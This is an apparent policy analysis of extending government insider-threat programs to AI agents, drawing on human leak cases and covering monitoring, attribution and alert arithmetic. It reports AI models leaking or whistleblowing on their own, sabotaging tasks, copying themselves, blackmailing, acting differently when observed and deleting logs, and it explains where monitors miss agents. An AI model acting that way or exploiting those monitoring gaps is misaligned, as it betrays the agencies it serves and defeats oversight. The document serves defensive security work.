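The national definition of an insider threat covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* criticized the policy for putting such different people under one heading, but that breadth is convenient for AI agents because nobody would have to settle whether a model meant any harm.

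The same phrase brings an agent's actions into the program indirectly. The employee who started the agent is an insider, and if the agent discloses something, she may have unwittingly done harm through her authorized access. A hub would then have grounds to open a case on her rather than on the agent.

### The argument for treating models as insiders

Pistillo and colleagues reduce the official definitions to two elements. An insider has authorized access, and an insider takes actions that can damage national security, whether on purpose or not. Their June 2026 memo then makes four claims:

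1. Agencies are giving AI models authorized access to sensitive information, networks and cleared staff.
2. These models are capable of harmful actions.
3. The risk they pose is therefore "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human insiders pose.
4. Existing programs do not adequately cover it.

The claim about access is well supported for unclassified work, where staff have built hundreds of thousands of agents. On classified networks, there is more evidence of chatbots than of agents. The memo also counts a "special understanding" of an organization as a form of access, and a model that scans an agency's systems for weaknesses would have that understanding. But a model with access still can't disclose anything without a tool for sending messages.

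The memo relies mostly on laboratory tests for evidence of harmful actions, and it matches each behavior to a category that security officials already use. Covert whistleblowing could be a leak, tampering with a task could be sabotage, and a model that copied itself elsewhere could be committing theft of government property. Ordinary mistakes could cause spills. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behavior in adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to deployment. Their evidence shows that models can do these things, which is enough to support the memo's claim. It doesn't show how often they would, which an agency would want to know when deciding how much to spend on the problem.

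"Functionally indistinguishable" is accurate about the damage, since leaking a classified assessment to a newspaper does the same harm to the exposed unit whether an analyst or an agent sent it. The phrase is much less accurate about prevention, because many of the measures that work on people have no effect on a model. The memo's recommendations reflect this. It lists the vetting of people as a measure to adapt, but for models it proposes adversarial testing, continuous monitoring and controls that hold even if a model tries to cause harm.

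The claim about coverage follows from the definitions, and Pistillo and colleagues are careful to say that most of the frameworks, not all, refer to a person. They also suggest that models may pose a higher risk than people because programs already monitor people. That would follow only if nothing else restrained a model. An agent with no email tool on an isolated network may be less able to leak than an analyst, who can leave the building and talk.

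### Which measures for people have a counterpart

Testing a model before deployment is a fairly good counterpart to vetting a person. A tester can put a model through the same temptation a thousand times, which an investigator can't do with a job applicant. But an applicant's record comes from real events, while a model's comes from invented situations that it may recognize. The Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) warn of this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, their joint guidance from May 2026. They add that many evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. A new version of a model also needs testing again, as if it were a new applicant.

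**Nondisclosure agreements** have only a weak counterpart for AI agents: an instruction not to disclose. Cleared employees promise to protect classified information, and they also sign a statement that the agency may monitor them and use what it finds against them in a criminal, security or administrative case. In the 2025 tests by Lynch and colleagues, an instruction not to disclose reduced leaking but did not end it. At an event held by the contractor GDIT and covered by MeriTalk, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advised, "Don't rely on the instructions you've given AI to provide the guardrails."

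**Fear of prosecution** has no direct counterpart for AI agents. A court can't imprison a model, and an agency that shuts one down has removed a tool without punishing anyone. Something like deterrence might still exist, since a model may behave better when it detects signs of observation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed more often when researchers suppressed its internal signals of being in a test. Agencies would be unwise to depend on this effect, because it also makes test results harder to trust. The threat of prosecution still applies to the people who configure and run agents.

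**Financial and personal indicators** have no counterpart for an AI agent. The minimum standards divide a program's information into counterintelligence and security files, network data, and human resources files, and only the network data would contain much about an agent. A hub could partly fill the gap with other sources, such as a developer's test results or reports of what the same model did for other customers. The closest thing to a foreign contact is probably text from an untrusted source that the agent has read, since the Five Eyes agencies warn that attackers can hide instructions in such text. A record of what an agent has read could therefore help an investigator in roughly the way a foreign-contact report does.

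**Reports by coworkers** would work differently for AI agents. According to DISA's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, employees often fail to report warning signs because they lack training or don't want to turn in a colleague. Loyalty should be less of a problem with software. But a coworker may notice drinking, anger or sudden wealth over months of shared work, whereas someone who uses an agent may see only a question and an answer. Existing training covers human behavior, so a user who saw an agent act oddly might treat it as a computer fault and call the help desk.

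The Five Eyes agencies suggest that a second agent could check a first agent's tasks against policy. This would be similar to a coworker reporting a colleague, and the second agent could keep up with the volume of tasks. The check would be less useful if both agents ran on the same model.

### Many copies of one model

If testing misses a flaw in a model, the agency may end up with thousands of agents that share it, whereas a failure in vetting a person leaves the agency with one bad employee.

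Suppose one of 1,000 analysts would leak a particular file to the press. Once the agency finds and removes that analyst, the danger from the group is gone. If 1,000 agents instead run on one model that would leak the file in one run out of 1,000, the expected number of leaks is the same when each agent reads the file once. But shutting down the agent that leaked leaves 999 others with the same probability of leaking it.

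Repeated runs increase the risk of disclosure. If each run has an independent probability *p* of a disclosure, the probability of at least one in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.001 and 1,000 runs, that is about 63%. An analyst who has read a troubling file and kept quiet will probably keep quiet when she reads it again, but an agent with no memory of earlier runs makes the decision anew each time.

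These figures are only an illustration, and real agents would not behave so uniformly. They have different instructions, tools and files, and tests by Lynch and colleagues show how much such details can matter. The Five Eyes agencies warn that even identical prompts can produce different actions, so rerunning an agent's task and seeing nothing wrong does not show that the original run was harmless.

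Running many copies of one model also has an advantage. An incident discovered in one agent gives the agency information about all the others, and the agency can correct them all at once, which no security office can do with its staff. But if the only safe response is to withdraw the model, a large part of the organization may lose its tools the same day.

### The case for treating an agent as software

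The rival view is that an agent is a computer system, and agencies already have rules for computer systems. Before a federal system goes into use, an official reviews its security controls and formally accepts the remaining risk. Administrators then limit what the system can access, log its activity and install updates. On this view, the word "person" in the insider-threat rules leaves no gap, because other rules cover machines.

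The Five Eyes guidance supports this view. It states that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and recommends managing them within established cybersecurity frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline. At the event where Barlet spoke, John Sahlin of GDIT likened agents to operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment, because both act autonomously at machine speed.

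Good practical reasons support this side. An administrator can limit an agent's access to one folder for ten minutes, a restriction that would make most human jobs impossible. Software has no privacy or career to protect, so an agency can record everything an agent does and cut off its access on slight suspicion. Insider-threat hubs, which employ behavioral scientists and consult privacy lawyers, lack the staff and methods to open files on hundreds of thousands of agents.

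The counterargument is that security reviews work best when a system does the same thing each time, whereas an agent chooses its own steps. It may have permission to read a file and permission to send an email, and the harm comes from its decision to put that file in that email. Insider-threat programs exist to address this kind of misuse of legitimate access. In an example from the Five Eyes guidance, an attacker takes over a procurement agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments, while the audit logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted identity. The guidance also warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat", and that controls designed for people do not always carry over to agents.

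That last warning weakens the case for simply adding agents to the existing programs, but the guidance also calls for measures that ordinary software seldom needs, such as checking whether an agent's stated intentions match its behavior and watching for changes in its goals.

It is probably better for system controls to determine what an agent can reach and for something like an insider-threat team to examine what it does with that access. Agencies would have to arrange this deliberately, because the two functions are often separate. The task force's guide advises programs not to share the details of their monitoring plans with the chief information officer's staff, who have some of the most powerful accounts on the network. If an agency treats agents purely as software, alerts about them may go to those staff instead of the hub, but if it treats them purely as insiders, the hub will receive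 alerts it has no method for interpreting.

The task force's guide assures employees that insider-threat programs exist to "monitor and detect anomalous behavior, not to monitor people". Taken literally, that principle would make it easier to extend the programs to AI agents.

### The Army's approach

Army Cyber Command describes its AI agents in the language of personnel management. Lt. Gen. Eubank said in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) that each agent has a work role and a job qualification record. It trains for the role, goes on a mission with a human watching, and retrains when it makes a mistake. He also said, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents* (2026), that agents train to the same standard as people and that humans still bear all responsibility for risk.

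This is a sensible way to find out whether an agent can do its job, but it doesn't establish whether the agent is trustworthy. A soldier in a cyber unit needs both a qualification and a clearance, and Eubank described an agent counterpart only to the qualification. He has also said of agents with assigned roles that "there's no rogue things going on here", but an agent could perform its role very well and still send a report to the wrong person when it finds apparent wrongdoing.

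Human supervision limits that risk more than the training does, at least while people can keep up. Eubank was more cautious about security in April, when he told reporters that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" in learning to defend the AI it uses, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

### What official guidance covers

Official insider-threat guidance in 2026 has dealt with AI mainly as a tool used by employees or by attackers against them. A June DCSA bulletin treats AI as a way staff could leak information. The agency's May letter to contractors describes a program made up entirely of employees, from the senior official to the people who take the training.

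The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes an insider as a person in *Defining Insider Threats*. In 2026, CISA updated its main insider-threat guide for the first time since 2020. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reported in September that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive employees but leaves out the risk from agents themselves. Rex Booth, the chief information security officer at the identity-security company SailPoint, argued that the category of insider now includes "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise". Several of the people calling for this broader definition, including Booth, work for companies that sell products for controlling such accounts.

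SecureWorld also noted that CISA's acting director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. In that case, a person with authorized access put information into an AI tool, rather than an agent acting on its own. Current insider-threat guidance is best able to address this kind of risk.

CISA's advice on agents is in the Five Eyes guidance, which it wrote with the National Security Agency and the other countries' cyber agencies. The guidance recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of approved agents, granting the least access each task requires, and having a person approve actions where a mistake would be serious, including sending data out of a network. Its worked examples cover attackers, bad configurations and errors that spread between agents, but none covers an agent that decides on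 its own to write to a regulator or a newspaper.

The Five Eyes agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They gave this nonbinding advice in the same month the War Department announced its agreements for AI on classified networks.

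## How human leakers were detected

In five of the best-known US leaks since 2010, the public record shows no automated alert that exposed the leaker. The agencies found out from someone outside, usually because a journalist or website had the material. The table lists the five cases, with approximate times that run from the first known removal or disclosure.

| Case | Access | Route out | Time until discovery | What led to discovery |
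|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst | Discs, then an upload | 4 months | An online contact told law enforcement |
| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor, systems administrator | Removable media | 11 months | Press publication, as his employer was looking for him |
| Reality Winner | Intelligence contractor | One printed report, by mail | 3 weeks | The news outlet contacted the agency |
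| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard computer technician | Posts to an online group | Over a year | The documents spread on social media |
| Vault 7 | CIA employee | Copying from a development network | About a year | WikiLeaks announced that it had the files |

### Manning

According to the Army appeals court opinion in *United States v. Manning*, published on FindLaw, Manning arrived at a base in Iraq in October 2009. Her job gave her access to military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, assessments of Guantanamo detainees and State Department cables. She copied files to discs, carried them to her living quarters and uploaded the first large batch to WikiLeaks in January 2010.

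WikiLeaks published a cable soon after Chelsea Manning leaked it and a helicopter video on April 5, but the court opinion doesn't indicate that either led the Army to her. On May 20 she began chatting online with Adrian Lamo, a hacker, and told him what she had done. He reported her on May 25, and the Army confined her about five days later. Her colleagues had little reason to notice the discs she used to copy files, since by her account everyone in the office used discs.

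Two senior Pentagon officials, Takai and Ferguson (2011), told the Senate in their *Joint Statement for the Record* that the Defense Department had only a limited ability to detect anomalous behavior on classified networks. In response, the department disabled writing to removable media on about 88% of SIPRNet computers. On the rest, it imposed strict controls, such as requiring two people for a transfer, and installed software that reported every write as it happened. It also began issuing smart cards to 500,000 users to track who was opening what. The State Department's cables came off the network altogether, as Serbu reported for Federal News Network. Officials quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2012) said that by 2012 the military was monitoring SIPRNet use and could report some anomalous behavior. Executive Order 13587 was part of the same response.

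Takai and Ferguson admitted that although better access controls could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, a general intelligence analyst would still need enormous amounts of data to do the job. An AI agent that answers questions from several databases at once needs similarly broad access.

### Snowden

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates the start of Snowden's mass downloads to July 12, 2012, when he was a systems administrator at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii. US intelligence agencies believe he removed about 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and JWICS.

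The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not set them off. Moving large numbers of files between servers was part of his job, so the copying looked like normal work. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive held far more than most people's and asked him about it, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. After he changed jobs in 2013, he made after-hours trips to his old building, a 20-minute drive away, where he no longer had any work to do.

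Edward Snowden's employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, started looking for him on June 3, 2013, after his unpaid leave ran out. It reported him to the NSA's security office on June 5, the day *The Guardian* published the first article based on his documents. He identified himself as the source four days later.

The Intercept (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics reject the review's conclusions. The committee did not interview Snowden, and its staff learned what his coworkers had said from officials who had read reports of their interviews. These are good reasons to be skeptical of the review's account of his motives. Its dates are more reliable because they come largely from NSA records.

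The NSA responded with a set of measures called "Secure the Net", which included two-person control over transfers to removable media, fewer users with special privileges, and continuous evaluation of cleared staff in place of occasional background checks. In August 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency still had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or fully implemented the technology to oversee them. The committee thought relatively simple steps, such as automatically detecting the misuse of bulk-download tools, would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took.

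### Winner

Winner's case shows how useful good records are once an agency knows about a leak. On May 9, 2017, she printed a Top Secret intelligence report that was a few days old and later mailed it to The Intercept. The outlet contacted the agency on May 30 about a planned story and provided a copy of the document.

An FBI affidavit, *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), describes how the search narrowed:

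1. The pages in the copy looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand.
2. An audit showed that six people had printed it.
3. A check of those six people's desk computers found that only Winner had been in email contact with the outlet.
4. An FBI agent spoke to her at home on June 3, and she admitted printing, removing and mailing the report.

Winner's email contact with The Intercept was weak evidence by itself. She had asked for a podcast transcript and received a confirmation, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*. Suppose one employee in 100 had written to the outlet for some equally innocent reason. In a workforce of 10,000, an alert on such emails would flag about 100 people. But the chance that any of the five others who printed the report had sent one would be only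 about 5%. Such an email would therefore have been nearly useless as an early warning, but it was valuable once the print records had reduced the suspects to six.

### Teixeira

Teixeira's unit had more warning than the organizations in the other cases, and the warnings came from people. He worked on computer systems for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and shared Top Secret information with a group on Discord, a chat platform. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the Air Force inspector general found that members of his unit "failed to take proper action" after learning of his "intelligence-seeking activities". The investigation found no evidence that his supervisors knew of the disclosures.

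Supervisors had seen Jack Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence and had told him to stop looking into material unrelated to his job. Some colleagues who knew more withheld details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The investigation began only in April 2023, after the documents had spread from a closed Discord server to Twitter and other networks, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*.

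The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, relieved the wing's commander and took the intelligence group off its mission, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). These measures were mostly punishments rather than new controls. In Defense One's *The Pentagon may need machines to help stop insider threats*, Gurpreet Bhatia, the Pentagon's principal director for cybersecurity, said the department still had to integrate its activity monitoring with its behavior analytics. He called it "kind of mindless" to receive a tip and not act on it.

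### Vault 7

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, in a release it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen them in spring 2016. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, in 2022.

The development network that held the tools had no user activity monitoring and no robust auditing of its servers, and its users shared administrator passwords. The network still met all of the agency's requirements at the time. With so few records, the task force could only estimate the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It also found that poor communication between the medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices had sometimes kept the agency from connecting warning signs about staff. It recommended, among other things, strict need-to-know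 access to hacking tools, with physical and technical barriers between groups of users.

The report became public because it was evidence in a court case. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, describes how Wyden then obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department. The task force's most worrying finding was that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the data to a foreign state and nobody had published it. It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the specialized networks outside its main office system.

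### Which clues an agent would leave

Pistillo and colleagues compare AI models with human insiders such as Manning and Snowden, but many of the clues in the five cases existed only because the leaker had a body and a life outside work.

An agent does not carry discs or crease paper. The restrictions on removable media that followed the Manning and Snowden leaks would not stop an agent from leaking by email, although they could still matter if an agent persuaded an employee to take files out. After-hours visits would not stand out either, since an agency may run agents all night. Agents also do not take leave, so a failure to return from it could not alert an employer.

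Investigators also lose conversation as a source of evidence when the leaker is an agent. Manning confided in a stranger, and a coworker remembered Snowden defending Manning's actions. An agent has no friends to confide in, but it produces text as it works, including tool calls and sometimes written reasoning. If the agency saves that text, investigators could have a far more complete record than a coworker's memory, though a model's stated reasons may not be what drove its behavior.

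Interest in files unrelated to the job is the clue that carries over best from human leakers to AI agents. Teixeira's colleagues noticed it in person, but security staff can find it in an agent's logs if the agent's job is defined narrowly enough. An agent told to search everything relevant to military readiness could open thousands of files without departing from its task, so volume is a poor signal, as it was with Snowden.

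An audit like the one in Winner's case would also work on AI agents, using records of who opened a document instead of who printed it. It would narrow the search much less if hundreds of agents had processed the same report. If the agents were working under employees' accounts, the audit might list people who had never seen the report. Investigators could not count on a confession to confirm who leaked it, as Winner's did, because a new run of the model would normally have no memory of the run that leaked the report.

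Agents may also leave less time for detection. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira collected or disclosed material over months, which gave their organizations repeated chances to intervene. An agent could read a file and email it in the same minute. Winner's case is the closest of the five human cases to this, because she leaked a single document. Nobody detected her before the outlet called. Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the false Philadelphia tip, which its model had apparently made no attempt to hide.

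Much as with human leakers, the discovery of an agent's leak would depend partly on who received it. A newspaper that received a classified file from an agent might well ask the agency about it, as The Intercept did. A regulator would probably ask too, at least to check whether the report was genuine. A foreign intelligence service would have strong reason to keep quiet. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who spied for Moscow, and note that some insiders concealed their actions for decades.

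### What the public cases leave out

These five cases cannot show how often the controls work. Agencies seldom publicize a leak they stopped early, so the famous cases are nearly all failures. That would be true whether insider-threat programs stopped 95 of every 100 attempted leaks or none.

The cases also differ in what they show about monitoring. Manning's network had little monitoring and the Vault 7 network had none, so these cases provide little evidence of how well it works. Automated alerts failed in Snowden's case, while the main failure in Teixeira's was not acting on what people saw. Auditing worked well in Winner's case, but only after the document had leaked.

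The public record also omits leaks that nobody has discovered, and more of these probably went to foreign governments than to the press. The record therefore likely understates both how many leaks agencies prevent and how many they never find.

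## User activity monitoring applied to agents

User activity monitoring (UAM) is the part of an insider-threat program most likely to catch an AI agent writing to an outsider, because it relies on computer records rather than a person's finances or travel. But officials wrote the UAM requirements for people at workstations. An agent on a server usually has no keyboard or screen, may be using an employee's account, and can send a message long before an analyst reads the alert.

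### The five capabilities in Directive 504

The US requirements come from Directive 504, which the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for classified systems, issued in February 2014. The directive defines UAM as the technical means to watch and log what "an individual" does, whenever the agency chooses, on any device that accesses government information. The purpose is to detect insider threats and support authorized investigations. NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, a technical bulletin from the National Insider Threat Task Force, lists the five minimum capabilities:

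1. **Keystroke monitoring** records what a user types, including text the user deletes before sending.
2. **Full application content** means the substance of emails and chats, along with any data the user imports or exports.
3. **Screen capture** saves images of what the user had on the screen.
4. **File shadowing** keeps track of a document after someone renames or moves it.
5. **Attribution** ties all of this data to a specific user.

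The National Insider Threat Task Force's 2024 guide lists the same first four capabilities but replaces attribution with the ability to set triggers. A trigger is a set of logical conditions that produces an alert when met, for example when a user copies a large number of files to a removable drive. A working program needs both, because analysts use triggers to find an event and attribution to identify who was responsible.

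National policy requires UAM only on classified networks, though the guide recommends it on unclassified networks too, and some agencies use it there. Most of the Defense Department's known agents are on GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work, so the requirement does not cover them. Agencies have also had difficulty installing UAM on some network segments used for special access programs and sensitive mission systems, where they rely on extra local auditing instead.

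The public text of the directive is out of date. NITTF lists a 2016 version with an added annex on privileged users, such as administrators, who have unusually powerful accounts, but the government has not released that version. The annex might cover accounts that belong to software, whereas the 2014 definition refers only to "an individual".

### What monitoring records on a server

In the readiness example from the first section, an officer asks an agent which units are likely to have problems over the next 60 days. UAM collects data at the device level, so on the officer's workstation it would record her typing the question and later reading the answer. The agent would search databases and send any email from a server, not from her workstation.

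An agency could install the same monitoring software on the server, but much of it would have nothing to record.

| Capability | What it would record for an agent on a server | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Keystroke monitoring | Usually nothing | Prompts and tool calls |
| Full application content | Messages and exports, if they pass through a monitored program | Tool calls, their results and the agent's output |
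| Screen capture | Usually nothing | The text in front of the model at each step |
| File shadowing | The movement of whole files | File operations, including everything the agent read |
| Attribution | Whichever account the agent used | The agent's identity and that of the person it acted for |

Some agents, however, operate a virtual desktop by reading the screen and moving a cursor, and screen capture would work on them much as it does on a person.

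The best records of the remaining activity come from the program that runs the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise organizations to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, including prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning, decisions and actions. These records differ in what they would contribute to an investigation.

Prompts include the user's question, the agent's standing instructions and any documents the program has added. Together they record nearly all the input the model had when it acted. No agency can get such a record for a human analyst, who may remember a conversation from years ago.

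Tool calls are the most useful record for detecting outside contact. A call to an email tool normally contains the recipient's address, the text and the time, in a fixed format that software can check. A call that runs code is harder to interpret, because the contact may become visible only when the code runs. The Five Eyes agencies also warn that tools may operate outside the boundary of the monitoring system. The agency monitoring the agent would then know that the agent had used a tool, but not everything the tool did, and would need network records to find out the rest.

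An agent's written reasoning has no counterpart in UAM for people. It might show that the agent regarded a document as evidence of a crime several steps before it tried to contact anyone. However, the reasoning is not fully reliable, and some developers give customers only a summary of it. It seems better to check the reasoning against the agent's actions, as the Five Eyes agencies suggest, than to trust it.

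Monitoring of file operations carries over most directly from people to agents, although agents often write new text instead of moving a document. File shadowing could track the maintenance report that the readiness agent opened, but it might not connect the report to a new paragraph based on it. Recognizing the information in that paragraph is the role of data-loss prevention.

Many of the basic records should already exist, because a separate federal instruction requires enterprise auditing of logons, file access, printing, exports and the use of special privileges on every system that holds national security information. The task force's guide warns agencies not to treat this auditing as a substitute for UAM, because it normally lacks keystrokes, screenshots and file contents. The missing keystrokes and screenshots matter less for an agent, which usually produces neither. Audit logs combined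 with prompts, tool calls and outputs could give a fuller account of an agent's work than UAM gives of a person's.

The agency would have to prevent the agent from changing or deleting those logs. In a hypothetical case from the Five Eyes agencies, an employee asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays*, a 2018 catalog of security controls from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, also includes backups on separate systems and read-only access to audit records. These are ordinary precautions against dishonest administrators and need little change for agents.

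Log volume is a harder problem. An agent's logs can be long and repetitive because the software running the agent may send the model much of the same text at every step. An agency that saves everything will have good evidence after an incident, but its analysts can read only a tiny fraction of the logs before one occurs.

### Who did it: three kinds of attribution

Suppose the readiness assessment reaches a reporter by email. What an investigator could reconstruct would depend heavily on which account the agent used.

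#### An agent using a person's credentials

If the agent worked under the officer's account, the logs would show that her account searched the databases and sent the email. This record would meet the fifth requirement of Directive 504, because it ties every action to a specific user. It would also suggest that she had leaked the assessment.

The monitoring on her workstation might help clear her. If she typed only the question, and no email to a reporter appeared on her screen, she probably did not write the email. But she could have told the agent in an earlier session, or in its standing instructions, to send it. To rule that out, the investigator would need the agent's prompts.

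Without logs from the agent itself, it can be difficult to establish that an agent was involved at all. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval, using the employees' own privileges. They tested detection methods five times on one workstation, using 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. Some of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which did the same things as an agent but connected to a service that was not an AI model. Two detection rules based only on behavior flagged every twin. A detector that also checked each program's configuration, its installation records and the remote service it used flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs.

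The test was too small to give reliable error rates, but it shows why an investigator should not expect to recognize an agent from its pattern of activity alone. The detector caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three, so a clean scan would be weak evidence that no agent had been present. Canale and Soulis excluded agents on remote servers, which would leave much less trace on the employee's computer.

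#### An agent with its own identity

If the agent had its own identity, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend, the investigator would know from the start that an agent had sent the email and could list the databases it searched and the tools it called.

But the agent's identity alone would not explain why it acted. The investigator would also need to know who started the run, who wrote the standing instructions, which model version the agent used and what it had read. On GenAI.mil, one employee can build an agent and share it with a team, so the person who wrote its instructions may never have seen the question that led to a disclosure. If the logs recorded only the agent's identity, the officer would no longer appear to be the leaker, but the investigator might not know whom to interview.

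The most useful record would contain two identities, the agent's and that of the person it was acting for. The task force's definition of a user allows this, since it includes a system process acting on behalf of an individual. The definition fits less well when an agent runs on a schedule rather than at someone's request, and the agency would then have to decide in advance which employee is responsible for the agent.

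The federal government has not settled how to keep such records. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a 2026 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to link agents' actions to both agent and human identities. The draft left open how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" someone, how to make its logs tamper-proof, and how to trace its actions back to a human authorization. They asked the public to comment on these questions by April 2, 2026.

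Booth and colleagues also asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. A permanent identity gives investigators a history to examine. Temporary credentials reduce the damage if someone steals them, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend credentials that expire when a task ends. An agency can get both advantages by issuing new credentials for each task and recording them all under one permanent identity.

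#### One agent calling another

Suppose the officer's agent asked a search agent for the data and then asked a correspondence agent to send a summary. The search agent's log would show an authorized query, and the correspondence agent's log would show a request from another approved agent, followed by an email. Neither log would record who or what had chosen the reporter as the recipient. That decision would appear only in the records of the officer's agent, if anyone had kept them.

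The Five Eyes agencies describe the same difficulty in a hypothetical case where several agents cooperate to approve payments or update records. Each agent handles a small part of the work, the logs are in different places, and nobody can easily determine which decision caused an error. Some agents can also create temporary sub-agents that operators may not see.

If the logs are separate, an investigator could probably identify which agent sent the email and when, but might not be able to trace it to the officer's question. The agencies recommend a unified log of exchanges between agents and a record of each grant of authority and when it expires. If every call also carried an identifier for the original task, the investigator could follow the chain from the email to the first prompt.

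An agency that uses another agency's classified network depends on the owner to monitor it under a written agreement, so its own insider-threat hub might have to request the logs from the owner. The agreement would need to cover agent logs as well as the usual workstation data.

### What counts as normal for an agent

Logs are of little use for early detection unless something selects the few sessions that an analyst should read. Behavioral analytics does this by comparing each user's activity with a record of what is usual. It has four parts:

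1. The software builds a **baseline** from past activity, such as the number of files an employee opens each day.
2. It calculates a **deviation score**, which measures how far new activity is from the baseline.
3. It raises an alert if the score passes a **threshold** that the program has set.
4. An **analyst** looks at the alert and decides whether it has an innocent explanation.

Suppose an analyst opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. On a day when she opens 90, her score is (90 − 40) / 10, or 5 standard deviations. If the threshold is 4, the software raises an alert. Real products combine many measures, but the principle is similar.

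Suppose an agent opens an average of 800 files a day, with a standard deviation of 1,000, because some tasks need a dozen files and others need several thousand. A day with 3,000 files would be only 2.2 standard deviations above the average. The baseline would be so broad that very little could count as unusual. An unauthorized disclosure might also involve only one file and one email, which would barely change the total.

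Late hours and bulk reading are also weak signals, because both are routine for many agents.

Employees' behavior changes gradually, but an agency can replace the model behind thousands of agents overnight. The new version may call tools in a different order, read more documents before it answers or write longer messages. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in security logs, describes how "concept drift" affects detectors that rely on historical data: normal activity changes and no longer matches the old baseline. After a model update, an agency could get thousands of alerts about harmless changes.

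An insider-threat program could build a new baseline for each version of an agent's model, but the detector would have little data on the new version during its first days of use. If the model already tended to contact outsiders, the baseline might also include that behavior as normal. Running the new version in a test environment first would help with both problems, provided the test work resembles the real work.

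One advantage of monitoring agents is that an agency can compare hundreds of copies of the same model doing the same job. It could collect enough sessions for a baseline in hours instead of months. The comparison works best when the job is narrow. If 500 agents check spare-parts inventories and only one tries to send an email, the difference is obvious. Agents that answer any question their users ask may have no typical session to use as a baseline.

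Combining several weak signals also helps. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that behavioral detectors alone "alert far too often", but became precise when the system weighted their signals by rarity, added them up for each identity and followed links between identities. For an AI agent, this might mean connecting an unusual file search with an unfamiliar tool and then a new recipient. The method depends on attributing activity to the right agent. If ten agents share an officer's account, the system will combine their behavior with hers. If each run appears under an unrelated identity, the system will have almost no signals to combine.

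Companies now sell behavioral analytics for agents. Exabeam expanded its product in April 2026 to cover agent activity in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026). A government buyer would need to know what share of innocent activity such a product flags on the buyer's own network (its false-positive rate).

### Why most alerts would be false

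Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when the thing it looks for is very rare. The following numbers are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not estimates for any real network:

- Agents run 5 million sessions a day.
- Five of those sessions contain an attempt to contact an outside party.
- The detector catches 95% of the attempts.
- It wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sessions.

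The detector would catch 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 real attempts on an average day. It would also flag 4,999,995 × 0.001, or about 5,000, innocent sessions, so about one alert in a thousand would be real. If each false alert took an analyst ten minutes to dismiss, a day's false alerts would take about 830 hours, or an eight-hour shift for 104 analysts.

In general, if *p* is the share of sessions with a real attempt, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

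*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Because *p* is one in a million here, the result depends almost entirely on *F*. Improving detection from 95% to 100% would add one real alert every four days and leave the 5,000 false ones in place. Reducing the false-positive rate makes much more difference:

| False-positive rate | False alerts per day | Real alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
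| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.75 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 4.75 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 4.75 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5 | 4.75 | 49% |

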